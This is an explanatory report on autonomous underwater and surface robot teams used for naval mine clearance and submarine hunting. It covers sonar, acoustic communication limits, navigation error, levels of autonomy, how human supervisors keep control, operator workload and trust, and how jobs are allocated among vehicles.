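# Autonomous robot teams in naval mine clearance and submarine hunting, and where human control enters

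## Mines, submarines and the robots that search for them

Navies use uncrewed vehicles, singly and increasingly in teams, to search for sea mines and submarines. Mine countermeasures (MCM) covers finding, avoiding, triggering and destroying sea mines. Anti-submarine warfare (ASW) covers detecting, classifying and tracking submarines and, if a commander orders it, attacking them. Crewed ships, aircraft and divers used to do nearly all of this work. Robots now do part of the searching, with supervision ranging from direct remote control to hours without contact. They go without contact partly because sea water blocks the radio links that people use to supervise drones in the air.

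The main argument for using robots in mine clearance is safety. CMRE's *Autonomous Naval Mine Warfare* describes clearance as difficult, slow and very dangerous. Its research aims include taking the human operator out of the minefield and speeding up the work by having several vehicles cooperate. In RAND's *Clearing Mines in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), the naval engineer Scott Savitz adds that clearance vessels move slowly, in predictable patterns, and have little to defend themselves with. A robot moving in the same pattern is just as easy to hit but has no crew aboard.

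Robots could help in ASW because frigates and patrol aircraft are expensive, and no navy has enough of them to watch a large area for weeks. According to CMRE's *Autonomous Anti-Submarine Warfare* (2026), Russia's new submarines are far quieter than Soviet ones, while NATO's ability to hunt them declined after 1989. Faggiani and Ferri (2024), in *Robotics at CMRE*, list persistence and lower cost among the advantages of robot networks. But they give no cost figures and their institute builds such networks, so the saving is better read as an expectation than as a measured result.

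Much of the public evidence on robot teams at sea comes from that institute, the Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE). CMRE is part of NATO's Science and Technology Organization, is based in La Spezia, Italy, and dates from 1959. In early 2024 it had about 143 staff, some 50 of them scientists, and it operates NATO's two research vessels. It publishes unusually detailed accounts of its sea trials, though it is usually reporting on its own equipment and software.

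### Mines and the ways of removing them

A naval mine is an explosive device left in the water to sink or damage ships and submarines. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Mine Gap* (2026) puts the price of a sophisticated modern mine at tens of thousands of dollars and notes that a speedboat can lay one. According to CMRE, a mine in that price range put the two-year-old, $2 billion USS Princeton out of the Gulf War in 1991. Mines can also deter shipping without exploding, or even without being laid. Savitz remarks that "the number of mines you need to create an effective minefield is zero", because shipowners only have to believe in the threat. In 2026 the possibility of a few Iranian mines helped to paralyse traffic through the Strait of Hormuz.

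*Naval Mine Warfare*, from the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, sorts mines first by position. A moored mine floats at the end of a cable that runs down to an anchor. A bottom mine lies on the seabed. A drifting mine goes where the current takes it. The buried mine, a bottom mine that has sunk into sand or mud, should be added to this list because it defeats much of the sonar that works well on the others.

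Mines also differ in how they fire. A contact mine fires when a ship touches it. An influence mine fires when it detects a passing ship's magnetic field, its noise or the drop in water pressure beneath its hull, and some designs require two of these signals together. A controlled mine fires when someone on shore sets it off. A mine's position does not determine its firing mechanism. The spiked ball on a cable is a moored contact mine, but a moored mine can also have an influence trigger.

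Minesweeping treats a whole area of water, so the crew need not know where any mine is. Against moored mines, two ships a safe distance apart drag a cable that cuts the moorings, and gunfire then destroys the mines at long range. Against influence mines, a ship, helicopter or uncrewed boat tows equipment that imitates a ship's magnetic and acoustic signature to set off the mines. A sweep with no explosion is only weak evidence that the area is clear, since a mine may be set to respond to a different signature or may have a counter that lets the first few ships pass.

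Minehunting goes after mines one at a time. It is slower per mine but more thorough, and it leaves a record of what lies where. It is also the form of clearance that most of the robot research concerns. Yordanova and Gips (2020), in *Coverage Path Planning with Track Spacing Adaptation for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, give the steps in order:

1. Detection: a sonar survey of the area picks out objects that stand out from the seabed.
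2. Classification: a person or a program judges whether each object has the size and shape of a mine. If it does, it is a mine-like contact (MILCO).
3. Identification: a closer look, by camera, short-range sonar or diver, settles whether the contact really is a mine and of what type.
4. Neutralisation: someone makes the mine harmless, commonly by exploding a small charge beside it.

Most objects found in the first step turn out to be rocks, wreckage or rubbish, so a lot of the labour is in the middle steps. CMRE ran the first three steps with robots off Portugal in September 2022. *Fully Automated MCM Missions with Heterogeneous Autonomous Assets During REP(MUS)22 and DYMS22* (Pailhas, Furfaro and colleagues, 2023) describes how one vehicle, MUSCLE, surveyed the seabed and classified objects with onboard software, while a smaller one, BIONDo, was assigned to identify them. The paper calls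 this the full MCM chain, but it ended with identification and an automatic report and did not include neutralisation.

### Submarines

The steps of ASW look similar at first. CMRE lists them as detect, classify, localise and track. Detection is noticing a sound or echo that might come from a submarine. Classification is deciding whether it came from a submarine or from something else, such as a whale, a fishing boat or a rock outcrop. Localisation is estimating where the submarine is, and tracking is keeping estimates of its position, course and speed up to date. Any attack needs a separate order.

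Delays matter more in hunting submarines than in hunting mines. A laid mine usually stays put, so a second vehicle can go to a contact hours or days later and still find it. A submarine moves, and its crew is trying to avoid detection, so a late report of its position may be useless. If a sensor fixes that position once and the submarine then travels at speed v in an unknown direction, after time t it may be anywhere in a circle of area π(vt)². Even at 5 knots (about 2.6 metres per second), that area is 7.5 square kilometres after ten minutes and more than 1,000 after two hours.

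Mines can also move. Moored mines shift on their cables, currents can drag an anchor downhill, and drifting mines have to be tracked. CMRE studies drifting mines separately and in 2025 used an uncrewed aircraft to detect, identify and track them.

### Vehicles and sensors

The main robot in minehunting research is the autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV), which is untethered and works without continuous remote control. Many AUVs look like torpedoes. MUSCLE, which can process its own sonar images, is 21 inches (53 centimetres) in diameter, while two people can carry BIONDo. An underwater glider is a slower type of vehicle that travels without running a propeller. It changes its buoyancy to sink and rise, and its wings turn part of that motion into forward travel. This makes it quiet and lets it stay out for weeks.

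Uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) are boats or ships with no one aboard. They can tow sweeping gear, and The National Interest's *Mine Warfare Is A Big Part Of The Navy's New Maritime Strategy* describes a US Navy system that does this, the Unmanned Influence Sweep System. Because USVs stay on the surface, they can use radio and satellite positioning all the time. For disposal, the last step of minehunting, navies have long used remotely operated vehicles. A cable carries live video to an operator and commands back to the vehicle. The cable limits range but avoids the communication problem that every free-swimming robot has, so direct human control is easier to keep in disposal than in any other underwater job.

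ASW teams mix these types. Faggiani and Ferri described a CMRE network with two AUVs towing arrays of hydrophones (underwater microphones), two gliders with acoustic sensors, three listening stations on the seabed, and two Wave Gliders, wave-propelled surface craft that can relay messages.

The main survey sensor for mines is side-looking sonar. A side-scan sonar sends sound pulses to the left and right of the vehicle's track and builds an image of the seabed, line by line, from the echoes. An object on the bottom shows up as a bright return with a dark acoustic shadow behind it. The beam spreads with distance, which blurs the image along the track by roughly the range multiplied by the wavelength and divided by the length of the sonar array. At 300 kilohertz the wavelength is 5 millimetres, so at a range of 100 metres a half-metre array blurs detail over about 1 metre, which is as large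 as many mines.

Synthetic aperture sonar gets round this by combining the echoes of many successive pulses as the vehicle moves, so that a short array can resolve as much detail as a much longer one. More pulses contribute at longer range, which offsets the loss of detail with distance. *Enabling Autonomous Mine Countermeasures for the NATO Alliance* (Dugelay, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reports that the resulting constant resolution has drastically improved the results of automatic target recognition (ATR), the software that finds and labels possible targets. The method works only if the vehicle measures its own motion between pulses to within a fraction of a wavelength. Buried mines remain hard to detect because the high frequencies that give sharp images barely enter the seabed. CMRE has been building a low-frequency version for them, since lower frequencies penetrate both the sediment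 and the object.

An acoustic camera, by contrast, gives fine detail over a very small area. BIONDo's camera has a range of up to 15 metres at 1.8 megahertz, or 5 metres at 3 megahertz, and covers a wedge 30 degrees wide. It is useful for closely inspecting a contact that another vehicle has already found, but not for searching a shipping channel.

Robots that hunt submarines typically use a towed array, a line of hydrophones that trails behind the vehicle. Differences in when a sound reaches each hydrophone give the direction of its source. The array can listen without any sound being sent out, which is passive sonar, or it can pick up echoes of sound sent from elsewhere. In multistatic sonar, the source and several receivers are in different places.

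### Talking and navigating under water

Sea water conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves within a short distance at the frequencies that carry useful amounts of data. Light travels farther in clear water but not over long ranges, which leaves sound as the remaining option. *Results from the Robocademy ITN* (2019), which reports on a European training network in marine robotics, calls acoustics the only means of sending messages beyond a few metres in shallow water, and adds that the channel is slow and unreliable.

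Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in the sea, so a message takes 3.3 seconds to cover 5 kilometres. A question and its answer take 6.7 seconds, plus any time needed to prepare the answer. Radio would cover 5 kilometres in 17 millionths of a second. A sound signal arrives both directly and as echoes off the surface and the bottom, at slightly different times, and these copies can blur or cancel one another. There are also shadow zones that a signal does not reach.

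Capacity is the tighter limit. *Networking Autonomous Underwater Vehicles to Automize Cooperative Missions* (Plein, Danielis and Parzyjegla) gives example rates of 100,000 bits per second at ranges up to 1 kilometre and 10,000 at 20 kilometres. Those are good rates, and JANUS is much slower. CMRE developed this signalling standard so that equipment from different makers could communicate, and NATO adopted it in March 2017. JANUS represents data as 6.25-millisecond tones that hop between 13 pairs of frequencies, which protects the message against echoes. It sends 160 tones per second, but the error-correcting code uses two tones for each bit of information, so the data rate is 80 bits per second. *Experimental Evaluation of JANUS Fast Modes in Very High Acoustic Frequency Bands* (Li and Zheng) confirms this rate.

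The table shows how long it takes at these rates to send a basic 64-bit JANUS message and a small sonar image of 100 kilobytes (800,000 bits). It leaves out travel time, lost packets and the extra tones that start each message.

| Data rate (bits per second) | 64-bit message | 100-kilobyte image |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (standard JANUS) | 0.8 seconds | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.06 seconds | 13 minutes 20 seconds |
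| 10,000 | under 0.01 seconds | 80 seconds |
| 100,000 | under 0.001 seconds | 8 seconds |

Vehicles can use JANUS as a common language for first contact, then switch to something faster if they share a better modem. In lake and coastal tests, Li and Zheng sent a JANUS-style opening message followed by data at up to 34,500 bits per second. They transmitted at around 115 kilohertz, ten times the standard frequency. Water absorbs such high frequencies much more quickly, so the faster link has a shorter range.

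A team also has to share the channel. In a simple scheme, the vehicles take turns, and each turn must leave enough silence for the message to reach the farthest member. A basic JANUS message with its opening tones lasts 1.1 seconds and takes another 3.3 seconds to travel 5 kilometres, so five vehicles need 22 seconds to transmit once each.

An AUV under way can send its operator a report of a probable mine, with its position and a confidence level. Sending the image is difficult unless the vehicle is close to a receiver or surfaces. Buoys with an acoustic modem below and a radio above can relay messages to a ship or satellite, but the underwater link still limits how fast data can be sent. In the 2022 trials, MUSCLE sent its command post its status, location and possible target detections.

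Satellite positioning relies on radio signals, so it fails underwater too. A submerged vehicle instead navigates by dead reckoning, adding up its own movements from a known starting position. It measures those movements with gyroscopes, accelerometers and usually a Doppler velocity log, which measures speed over the seabed from the change in pitch of echoes. Small errors accumulate until the vehicle gets a position fix from an outside source.

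The growth rate of BIONDo's navigation error is uncertain. Pailhas and colleagues report an error as low as 0.04% of distance travelled in a straight line, but their example of 4 metres over 1 kilometre is 0.4%. Other figures for the same navigation unit suggest that 0.04% is too low. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Phins Compact C3 INS* lists 0.2% on a 1-kilometre line, and Hydro International's *Teledyne Gavia Launches iXblue Phins Compact C3 Module* gives 0.3% for the unit in a different AUV. Over 10 kilometres, an error of 0.04% would be 4 metres, 0.2% would be 20 metres and 0.3% would be 30 metres.

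That difference matters in minehunting because, as Hunter, Connors and Dugelay point out, both vehicles need accurate navigation when one searches and another goes back to identify the contact. If each is independently off by 20 metres, the combined error is typically about 28 metres (the square root of 20² + 20²). BIONDo's acoustic camera reaches 15 metres at most, so the second vehicle could arrive at the reported position, fail to detect the contact, and have to start a small search.

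A vehicle can correct its position estimate in three ways, each with a drawback. It can surface for a satellite fix, which interrupts the work and may reveal its presence. It can measure its distance from seabed beacons, which must be laid first, or from a ship, which then has to stay nearby. Vehicles can also exchange position estimates and measure the distances between them. Plein and colleagues describe a simulation in which two AUVs did this with one packet of up to 192 bytes every ten seconds, with half the packets lost. The position uncertainty stayed bounded and close to the result with unlimited communication, whereas without any exchange it grew without limit. The scheme can still need about 150 bits per second from each vehicle, nearly twice what standard JANUS carries.

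## What is delegated to a robot team and how people supervise it

An operator who can exchange only short messages with a submerged vehicle cannot steer it, so people have to delegate many decisions to it before launch. How much they delegate varies widely, and the usual terms describe it poorly.

### Remote control, automation and autonomy

Under remote control, a person makes every decision while the vehicle is running, as with a disposal vehicle on a cable. An automated vehicle follows a fixed script. An AUV that runs twenty parallel tracks 100 metres apart and then surfaces is automated, however long it stays away. Autonomy is a system's ability to choose between actions within set limits without an operator's input at that moment. If the same AUV detects a drop in its sonar range and moves its tracks closer together, it has some autonomy.

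The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) similarly distinguishes automated equipment, which follows rigid rules and leaves other situations to an operator, from autonomous systems, which can formulate several courses of action and select one. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an autonomous system's choices can also follow rules written in advance, such as "if sonar range falls below 80 metres, close up the tracks". Predictability may be a more useful test. Smith and Biggs's 2019 paper on British naval research, *Securing interoperable and integrated command and control of unmanned systems*, uses a definition under which an autonomous system's overall activity is predictable but its individual actions may not be. For example, a supervisor knows that the AUV will search its assigned area but not where it will be at a given time.

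Autonomy is also separate from the power to do harm. An influence mine can sink a ship with nobody involved, but under these definitions it is merely automated because it fires by a fixed rule.

### Delegation by function

A vehicle can have a lot of freedom in one job and none in another. The UK maritime industry's code of practice for autonomous surface craft, which the National Academies reproduce, has six levels of control. Level 0 is a crewed vessel. At level 1 (Operated), the operator makes all decisions. At level 2 (Directed), the vessel suggests actions but needs permission to take them. At level 3 (Delegated), it announces what it intends to do and goes ahead unless the operator objects within a set time. At level 4 (Monitored), it acts and reports. At level 5 (Autonomous), it acts without having to tell anyone.

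The table applies that scale to an imagined minehunting AUV that can replan its own search but cannot destroy anything.

| Function | What the vehicle may do | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Steer, avoid obstacles and correct for currents | 5 |
| Search pattern | Respace and reorder its tracks inside a box that the operator drew | 5 |
| Classification | Label contacts as mine-like and report the labels | 4 |
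| Allocation of jobs | Propose that a second vehicle inspect a contact, and send it if nobody objects | 3 |
| Use of a weapon | Nothing, since it carries no explosive | None |

The average of the four numbers is 4.25, which doesn't help anyone decide whether the vehicle is safe to launch. A single autonomy label can also mislead, because a harmless vehicle can rank far above one that carries an explosive. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's scheme defines a system as "fully autonomous" if it carries out its assigned mission within a defined scope, adapting to conditions, with no human intervention. The AUV meets this definition while it searches, but a disposal vehicle that places a charge beside a mine under an operator's continuous direction counts only as teleoperated.

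The UK code allows levels of autonomy to differ between functions on one vessel. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping regulator, defines four degrees of autonomy and accepts that a ship may move between them during a voyage. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020), a review covering underwater and aerial vehicles, discusses the confusion that autonomy scales can cause and notes that a 2012 task force report to the US Department of Defense reflected the same problem.

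### A team and several separate vehicles

Robots form a team when they change their plans in response to one another. Suppose two AUVs are each assigned half of a search area and one breaks down. They are a team if the working one takes over some of the missing tracks instead of only finishing its own half and returning. Vehicles that would do the same thing whatever the others reported are not a team, even if one operator launched them all.

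Sharing data does not by itself mean that vehicles coordinate their actions. *Interoperability Among Unmanned Maritime Vehicles* (Costanzi, Fenucci and colleagues, 2020) describes an October 2017 sea trial off La Spezia in which an Italian AUV joined CMRE's submarine-hunting network, despite differences in control software and acoustic modems. The trial was a real achievement in interoperability, the ability of different systems to work together, but a vehicle can pass on sonar echoes without ever changing course in response to what another vehicle heard.

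Teams also vary in how closely their members coordinate. In a European project called GREX, which Costanzi and colleagues review, vehicles moved in formation so that their sonars together covered a wider strip. The formation was planned in advance, which limited it to fairly flat seabed. A later project, MORPH, aimed for a group that changed shape as it met new terrain. This is more useful over rough ground but harder to supervise, because something unexpected met by one vehicle can change what all the others do. If the acoustic link fails, the vehicles return to separate plans.

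### In, on and out of the loop

People often describe human control by the person's place in a decision loop. With a human in the loop, the system waits for approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene in time.

Writers use the term "human in the loop" loosely. A scheme from the American Bureau of Shipping, a ship classification society, applies it both to a computer that acts unless someone vetoes its plan within a time limit and to one that acts first and informs the person afterwards. By the definitions above, the first puts the human on the loop, and the second may leave the human out of it. Costanzi and colleagues write of keeping people in the loop of decision-making and, in the same abstract, of involving operators only at a supervisory level. Saying that a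 system has "a human in the loop" therefore means little without specifying which function the

 term refers to and whether the system waits for a human decision before acting.

Under water, whether a human is in, on or out of the loop depends on the communications link as much as on the software. Suppose an AUV will be out of communication for six hours. If it needs permission to inspect a contact, it has to wait or skip the contact. If it is designed to announce its intention and allow ten minutes for a veto, it will go ahead without anyone having heard the announcement. The same software that was designed to keep a human on the loop then leaves the human out of it.

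In the top two degrees of the automation scale from Bureau Veritas, a classification society, the system gathers and analyses the information, decides, and starts the action. The two degrees differ only in whether the human is always informed or is informed only in an emergency. For a submerged vehicle, which of these applies can depend on whether it is in range of a modem.

### Control without contact

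Human control requires authority, information and time. During those six hours, the operator may formally keep full authority but has no current information and no way to act. Control therefore has to come from limits set before launch, conditions for aborting, and review after recovery.

The limits can cover the search area, minimum and maximum depth, speed, how close the vehicle may come to a suspected mine, when it may transmit sound, and the latest time for its return. These limits need margins. For example, the software checks the search boundary against the vehicle's calculated position, which can be wrong. At 3 knots, a vehicle covers about 33 kilometres in six hours. With a navigation error of 0.2% to 0.3% of distance travelled, it could then be 67 to 100 metres from its calculated position, if the errors build up as they do on a straight run. If the true limit is a shipping lane,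 the operator should draw the boundary at least 100 metres short of it.

The British MAPLE programme puts much of its human control at the planning stage. In *Towards deployment, how the UK MAPLE architecture is being developed*, Smith, Astle and Biggs (2020) explain that planning software turns a high-level goal into a plan and generates a rehearsal track for every vehicle, which people review and approve. Smith and Biggs (2018) describe another component that automatically tests proposed plans against policy. This check can catch a track through a forbidden zone only if someone has entered that zone into the system.

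Abort conditions cover problems that arise later, such as a leak, a low battery, a failed sonar, or a position estimate that has become too uncertain. Each needs a prescribed response, and surfacing is not always safe, since the vehicle might come up under a ship or in view of an enemy. A team also needs a rule for how long to wait before treating a silent member as lost. Suppose five vehicles take turns transmitting, each once every 22 seconds, and half of all messages are lost at random. If a vehicle treats a teammate as lost after ten missed messages, just under four minutes, the chance of at least one false alarm about that teammate during the six hours is nearly 40%. Waiting for twenty missed messages takes over seven minutes and cuts the chance to about 1 in 2,000. Real losses come in clusters, because a vehicle in an acoustic shadow zone loses every message, so the safe wait is probably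 longer.

After recovering a vehicle, people can compare its track with the plan, review the sonar data and send a vehicle back to any strip it missed. This works for searching because they can usually search a missed strip the next day, although no ship should cross it in the meantime. An explosion cannot be undone, which is one reason the rules on the use of force need separate treatment.

A person who sets controls before launch has authority and plenty of time, but must rely on a forecast of what the robots will encounter. This method suits a survey of a charted seabed much better than a chase after a submarine whose captain is trying to be unpredictable.

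### MAPLE and the aim of one operator

Many vehicles stay in contact for at least part of a mission, especially on the surface, and navies want a few people to supervise a lot of them. MAPLE (Maritime Autonomous Platform Exploitation) began in 2013 under Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, with QinetiQ, BAE Systems, Thales and SeeByte among its contractors. In 2018 Smith and Biggs wrote that running a squad of uncrewed vehicles would require several operators per vehicle. MAPLE was meant to let one operator in an existing warship operations room plan, task and manage missions with several vehicles.

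By mid-2019 the programme had integrated 48 different vehicles from 23 organisations, mostly at three live events, in Britain in 2016 and 2019 and in Australia in 2018. This is a cumulative total, so it does not show how many vehicles anyone supervised at once.

The evidence on people is thinner. In live and simulated experiments, the researchers compared a level of autonomy that experts considered realistic with a higher one. They measured workload by questionnaire and asked operators questions to test their awareness of the situation. As Smith and Biggs reported in 2019, while the analysis was still being finished:

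- Overall performance did not differ significantly between the two levels of autonomy, partly because operators were more comfortable with the lower one.
- Once established, a team of four could operate more than 20 vehicles, though some of these were in transit and needed little attention.
- Workload and performance changed markedly when missions became more complex or when the environment made the autonomy work less well.
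- Operators wanted to understand what the software was doing, and preferred to change the level of autonomy themselves rather than have the system change it for them.

Smith and Biggs don't give the total number of participants or separate the results at sea from those in simulation. Without a sample size, "not significantly different" could mean that extra autonomy made no difference or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Four people with 20 vehicles is a big improvement on several people per vehicle, but still short of one operator running a team when several vehicles need help at once.

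Smith and colleagues later concluded that the design could integrate many vehicles without more operators and, "within limits", without overloading the operations room, though some existing roles would have to be reallocated. A later experiment did not establish those limits. *Integrating maritime autonomous systems (MAS) into the future force*, by McIntyre, Astle and Biggs, describes tests in January and February 2022 of how a whole naval force might share its vehicles. One hypothesis was that the commanders responsible for air, surface and submarine threats could allocate vehicles among themselves with no increase in workload. The opening workshop produced no conclusive answer. Simulated missions with two operations rooms followed and led to some conclusions about coordination. Experienced operations-room staff were hard to recruit for them, and the researchers suggested using trainees,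 reservists or recent retirees. Small samples are common in this field because of this difficulty. MARIN, the Dutch maritime research institute, had 12 naval professionals take part in its simulator study of a future frigate with four USVs.

### How many vehicles one person can watch

There is no fixed number of vehicles that one operator can supervise. Suppose each vehicle asks for help twice an hour and each request takes four minutes on average. Five vehicles keep the operator busy for 40 minutes of every hour. If requests arrive at random and vary in length as the standard queueing model assumes, the average wait for the operator's attention is 8 minutes. With seven vehicles, the operator is busy for 56 minutes of every hour and the average wait rises sevenfold, to 56 minutes. An operator who copes well in a calm trial may therefore be quite close to failing.

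The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a proposal for civilian shipping called the "six-ships concept", in which one person supervises up to six vessels in quiet open water, inspecting each for about ten minutes every hour. With six ships, these inspections would fill the hour and leave no time to deal with a problem. Each ship would also go unwatched for 50 minutes of every hour unless an alarm sounded. The review adds that current interfaces struggle to support effective monitoring of even one uncrewed vessel.

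Aircraft and land robots have been used with higher ratios of robots to supervisors. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots of mixed types, but the person's measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. It also describes trials by DARPA, the US military research agency, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, some of the time without communications or satellite positioning. The aircraft trials are closer to underwater work because the aircraft had to continue on the instructions they already had.

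The experiment nearest to minehunting used a simulated seabed. Gupta and Srivastava (2023), in *Optimal Fidelity Selection for Human-Supervised Search*, recruited 100 people online, in five groups of 20, to look for mines in short underwater videos that piled up in a queue. Participants could watch each video at a slow speed or at three times that speed. They also had to respond when a green light turned red, and their reaction times helped a statistical model estimate whether their workload was normal or high. People under high workload found a clearly smaller share of the mines at the fast speed. Workload made little difference at the slow speed, but the queue grew.

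The researchers then had software choose the speed from the estimated workload and the length of the queue. Scores were 26.5% higher than those of people who chose the speed themselves. When the software could also pass videos to a less accurate automatic detector, the improvement was 50.3%. The score rewarded mines found and deducted points for false alarms and waiting videos, so this does not mean people found 50% more mines. Each person also reviewed a stream of videos rather than supervising a team. But a supervisor with several vehicles has a queue too, and people in this experiment managed theirs rather badly on their own.

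Evidence from real vessels is scarce. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) includes a trial on the water in which five participants took over an autonomous research vessel from a control station, while imagining they were captains responsible for ten ferries. The trial informed interviews about awareness, workload and trust, but five people are too few to establish how many vessels one person can supervise. Holloway (2025), in *Naval Engineers Control Unmanned Vessels Across Countries from Mission Operation Center*, reports a US Navy test in which staff in Italy controlled several USVs off Portugal. The test shows that distance is no great obstacle for surface craft with good links, but not how many vehicles those staff could have handled when things went wrong.

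### Trust and over-reliance

Supervisors also have to decide when to trust the software. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with 193 novices at desktop computers (*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, 2023). In each of 120 missions, software recommended one of two uncrewed air, ground or surface vehicles, and the participant accepted the recommendation or chose the other vehicle. The software's advice was correct on 65% of missions for some participants and 90% for others. Some participants saw a moderately detailed explanation, and others saw a fuller one that showed how the software had reached its scores.

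With fuller explanations, participants correctly accepted good advice, and correctly judged the information behind it, 94% of the time instead of 88%. Correct decisions took 13.5 seconds instead of 18, and reported workload fell slightly. But among participants given fuller explanations, those with the less reliable adviser rejected 76% of its wrong recommendations, while those with the more reliable one rejected 65%. The group with the more reliable adviser seem to have checked less because the software was usually right. This finding is tentative because it comes from a planned comparison, and the broader test showed no significant interaction between reliability and explanation.

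More reliable software is still safer, even though people catch a smaller share of its errors. If the software gives wrong advice on 35 missions in 100 and people catch 76% of the errors, about eight bad choices get through. If it is wrong on 10 and people catch 65%, between three and four do. But a navy that counts on its operators to catch a fixed share of errors will overestimate its protection as the software improves.

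Letting people request more information did not solve this. In two experiments reported in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), the adviser was right 80% of the time and participants could call up a fuller explanation. They did so on only 41% of missions, and no more often when told a mission was high-risk, though only their bonus was at risk. Having the choice did not make them more accurate. Pooling these experiments with four earlier ones, the researchers found that fuller explanations help people accept good advice but not reject bad advice, and make them more inclined to agree with the adviser. All the pooled studies used much the same desktop task, so trained naval operators might behave differently.

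Some kinds of information are more useful than others. In the same type of task, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that explanations improved accuracy while confidence scores did not. In a test of 18 people monitoring autonomous ground and aerial vehicles, *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) found that touch signals improved awareness without adding to workload.

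A submerged AUV can send a confidence score far more easily than the sonar image that would let a person judge the contact independently. Its supervisor is therefore likely to get the kind of information that helped least in the desktop studies.

Trust is a poor guide to how much monitoring uncrewed maritime vehicles need. Costanzi and colleagues blame a lack of confidence for the vehicles' slow spread and expect people to monitor them less as trust develops. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants trusted the 90% adviser more (3.14 against 2.30 on a five-point scale), yet even with the fuller explanations they failed to catch about a third of its wrong recommendations. It would be better to base any reduction in supervision on the vehicle's measured error rate on the particular function, in conditions like those of the mission.

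## Tasking: how an order becomes jobs for several vehicles

A commander's order to a robot team might be as short as "search this box and identify what you find". No vehicle can act on that directly. Tasking means turning the order into specific jobs and assigning them to vehicles. Some of those jobs can't be defined until the search is under way.

### From order to job list

Suppose the box measures 4 kilometres by 2 and the commander wants an answer in 12 hours. The order also needs constraints, such as a shipping lane to avoid and a minimum height above the seabed. With tracks 100 metres apart, the survey takes 20 passes of 4 kilometres, or 80 kilometres. One AUV at 3 knots would need more than 14 hours, not counting turns. Two AUVs would finish in a little over 7 hours and leave nearly 5 for identification. The planner therefore creates two search jobs, each with half the box, a finishing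 time and the constraints. The identification jobs have to wait for the first contacts.

*NATO's Digital Ocean* (Trevethan, 2025) shows a similar scheme at NATO. The desired effect, the available assets, the authorities and the rules of engagement enter at the top. They are translated into tasks with control measures, and then into actions for single vehicles, which send status reports back up. In the example, the desired effect is to have a box searched within 12 hours, a task is "search the western half", and an action is "run this track at this depth".

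Software can do part of the planning. Pailhas and colleagues describe a program that CMRE used throughout the 2022 trials to plan MUSCLE's search of each box. It allows for the blind strip directly beneath a side-looking sonar and can account for earlier surveys. It can optimise for different goals, such as a low average probability of missing a mine or uniform coverage. It maps the predicted performance across the box, so a person approving the plan can look for weak spots instead of relying on one overall percentage.

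### CATL, a shared language for jobs

Vehicles from different navies usually run different control software, so one vehicle may be unable to interpret a job created by another. The Collaborative Autonomy Tasking Layer (CATL) is a draft protocol intended to solve this problem. According to *MAS Interoperability phase 2*, a British defence laboratory's requirement published on Contracts Finder, the work began in a NATO research group, SCI-288. That group ended with a simulated mine mission in which vehicles running four autonomy frameworks worked together. A second group, SCI-343, formally started in March 2021 to develop the protocol's messages further, decide how to encode them and add jobs for another kind of mission, probably anti-submarine warfare.

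CATL defines standard types of job, such as mine identification and mine clearance, and a minimal language for sharing jobs and reporting progress. When a vehicle receives an identification job, its own software still determines how it steers to the contact. The navies therefore have to agree on what the job is, but they needn't share their control software.

The protocol also includes compact encodings for weak links. In an invented example, a job fits in 56 bits: 4 for one of 16 job types, 28 for a position to the nearest metre in a box 10 kilometres square, 11 for a deadline to the minute within one day, 8 for a job number and 5 for the identity of one of 32 vehicles. Standard JANUS could send this in 0.7 seconds, leaving out the message's opening tones and addressing. The same job written as 100 characters of ordinary text would take 10 seconds. Schneider and Schmidt, in *Unified Command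 and Control for Heterogeneous Marine Sensing Networks*, use a similar approach to compress commands and status reports. But sender and receiver need identical definitions. If an update changes job type 7 from "identify" to "search", a vehicle with the old version will do the wrong job.

### Central assignment and auctions

CATL allows a central planner to assign jobs directly and vehicles to claim unallocated jobs. Auctions are a common way to organise these claims. Each vehicle bids its estimate of the resources it would need for a job, and the lowest bidder takes it.

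Suppose the survey has just finished, a little over 7 hours into the mission, and has found two mine-like contacts. Two small AUVs, A and B, are free to inspect them, and each can take one. The table gives the time each vehicle would need, including travel.

| | Contact 1 | Contact 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| Vehicle B | 3 hours | 6 hours |

If the auction accepts the lowest bid first, A gets contact 1, which takes it 2 hours, and B gets contact 2, which takes it 6. The total is 8 hours of vehicle time, and B finishes more than an hour after the commander's deadline. The best assignment sends A to contact 2 and B to contact 1. Each job then takes 3 hours, for a total of 6, and both vehicles finish well before the deadline. Accepting the lowest bid first gives a worse result because it doesn't account for how much time A saves over B, which is three hours at contact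 2 but only one at contact 1.

A central planner with all four times would find the better assignment immediately, but getting the times to it is difficult. Five vehicles and 40 contacts produce 200 separate times, which change as the vehicles move. If each vehicle visits several contacts, the planner also has to choose the order of visits, and finding the best plan soon takes a lot of computing.

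*Dynamic Task Allocation for Multiple AUVs Under Weak Underwater Acoustic Communication* (2026) compares the two approaches in a simulation with four AUVs and 12 jobs in an area 2 kilometres square. A central solver took about 500 seconds to produce a plan that would take 2,213 seconds to carry out. In the auction, vehicles bid for bundles of jobs and compared their lists of winning bids with their neighbours'. An improved version averaged 3,654 seconds with perfect communications, about 65% longer than the central plan. With the worst communications it averaged 3,970 seconds, and the vehicles still completed every job without duplicating any.

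So the auction added over 1,400 seconds, and the bad link added only about 300 more. This is a good reason to plan centrally whenever a link exists. But the simulated vehicles started close together, which probably made their early bidding easier than it would be for a scattered team, so a bad link may cause a longer delay at sea.

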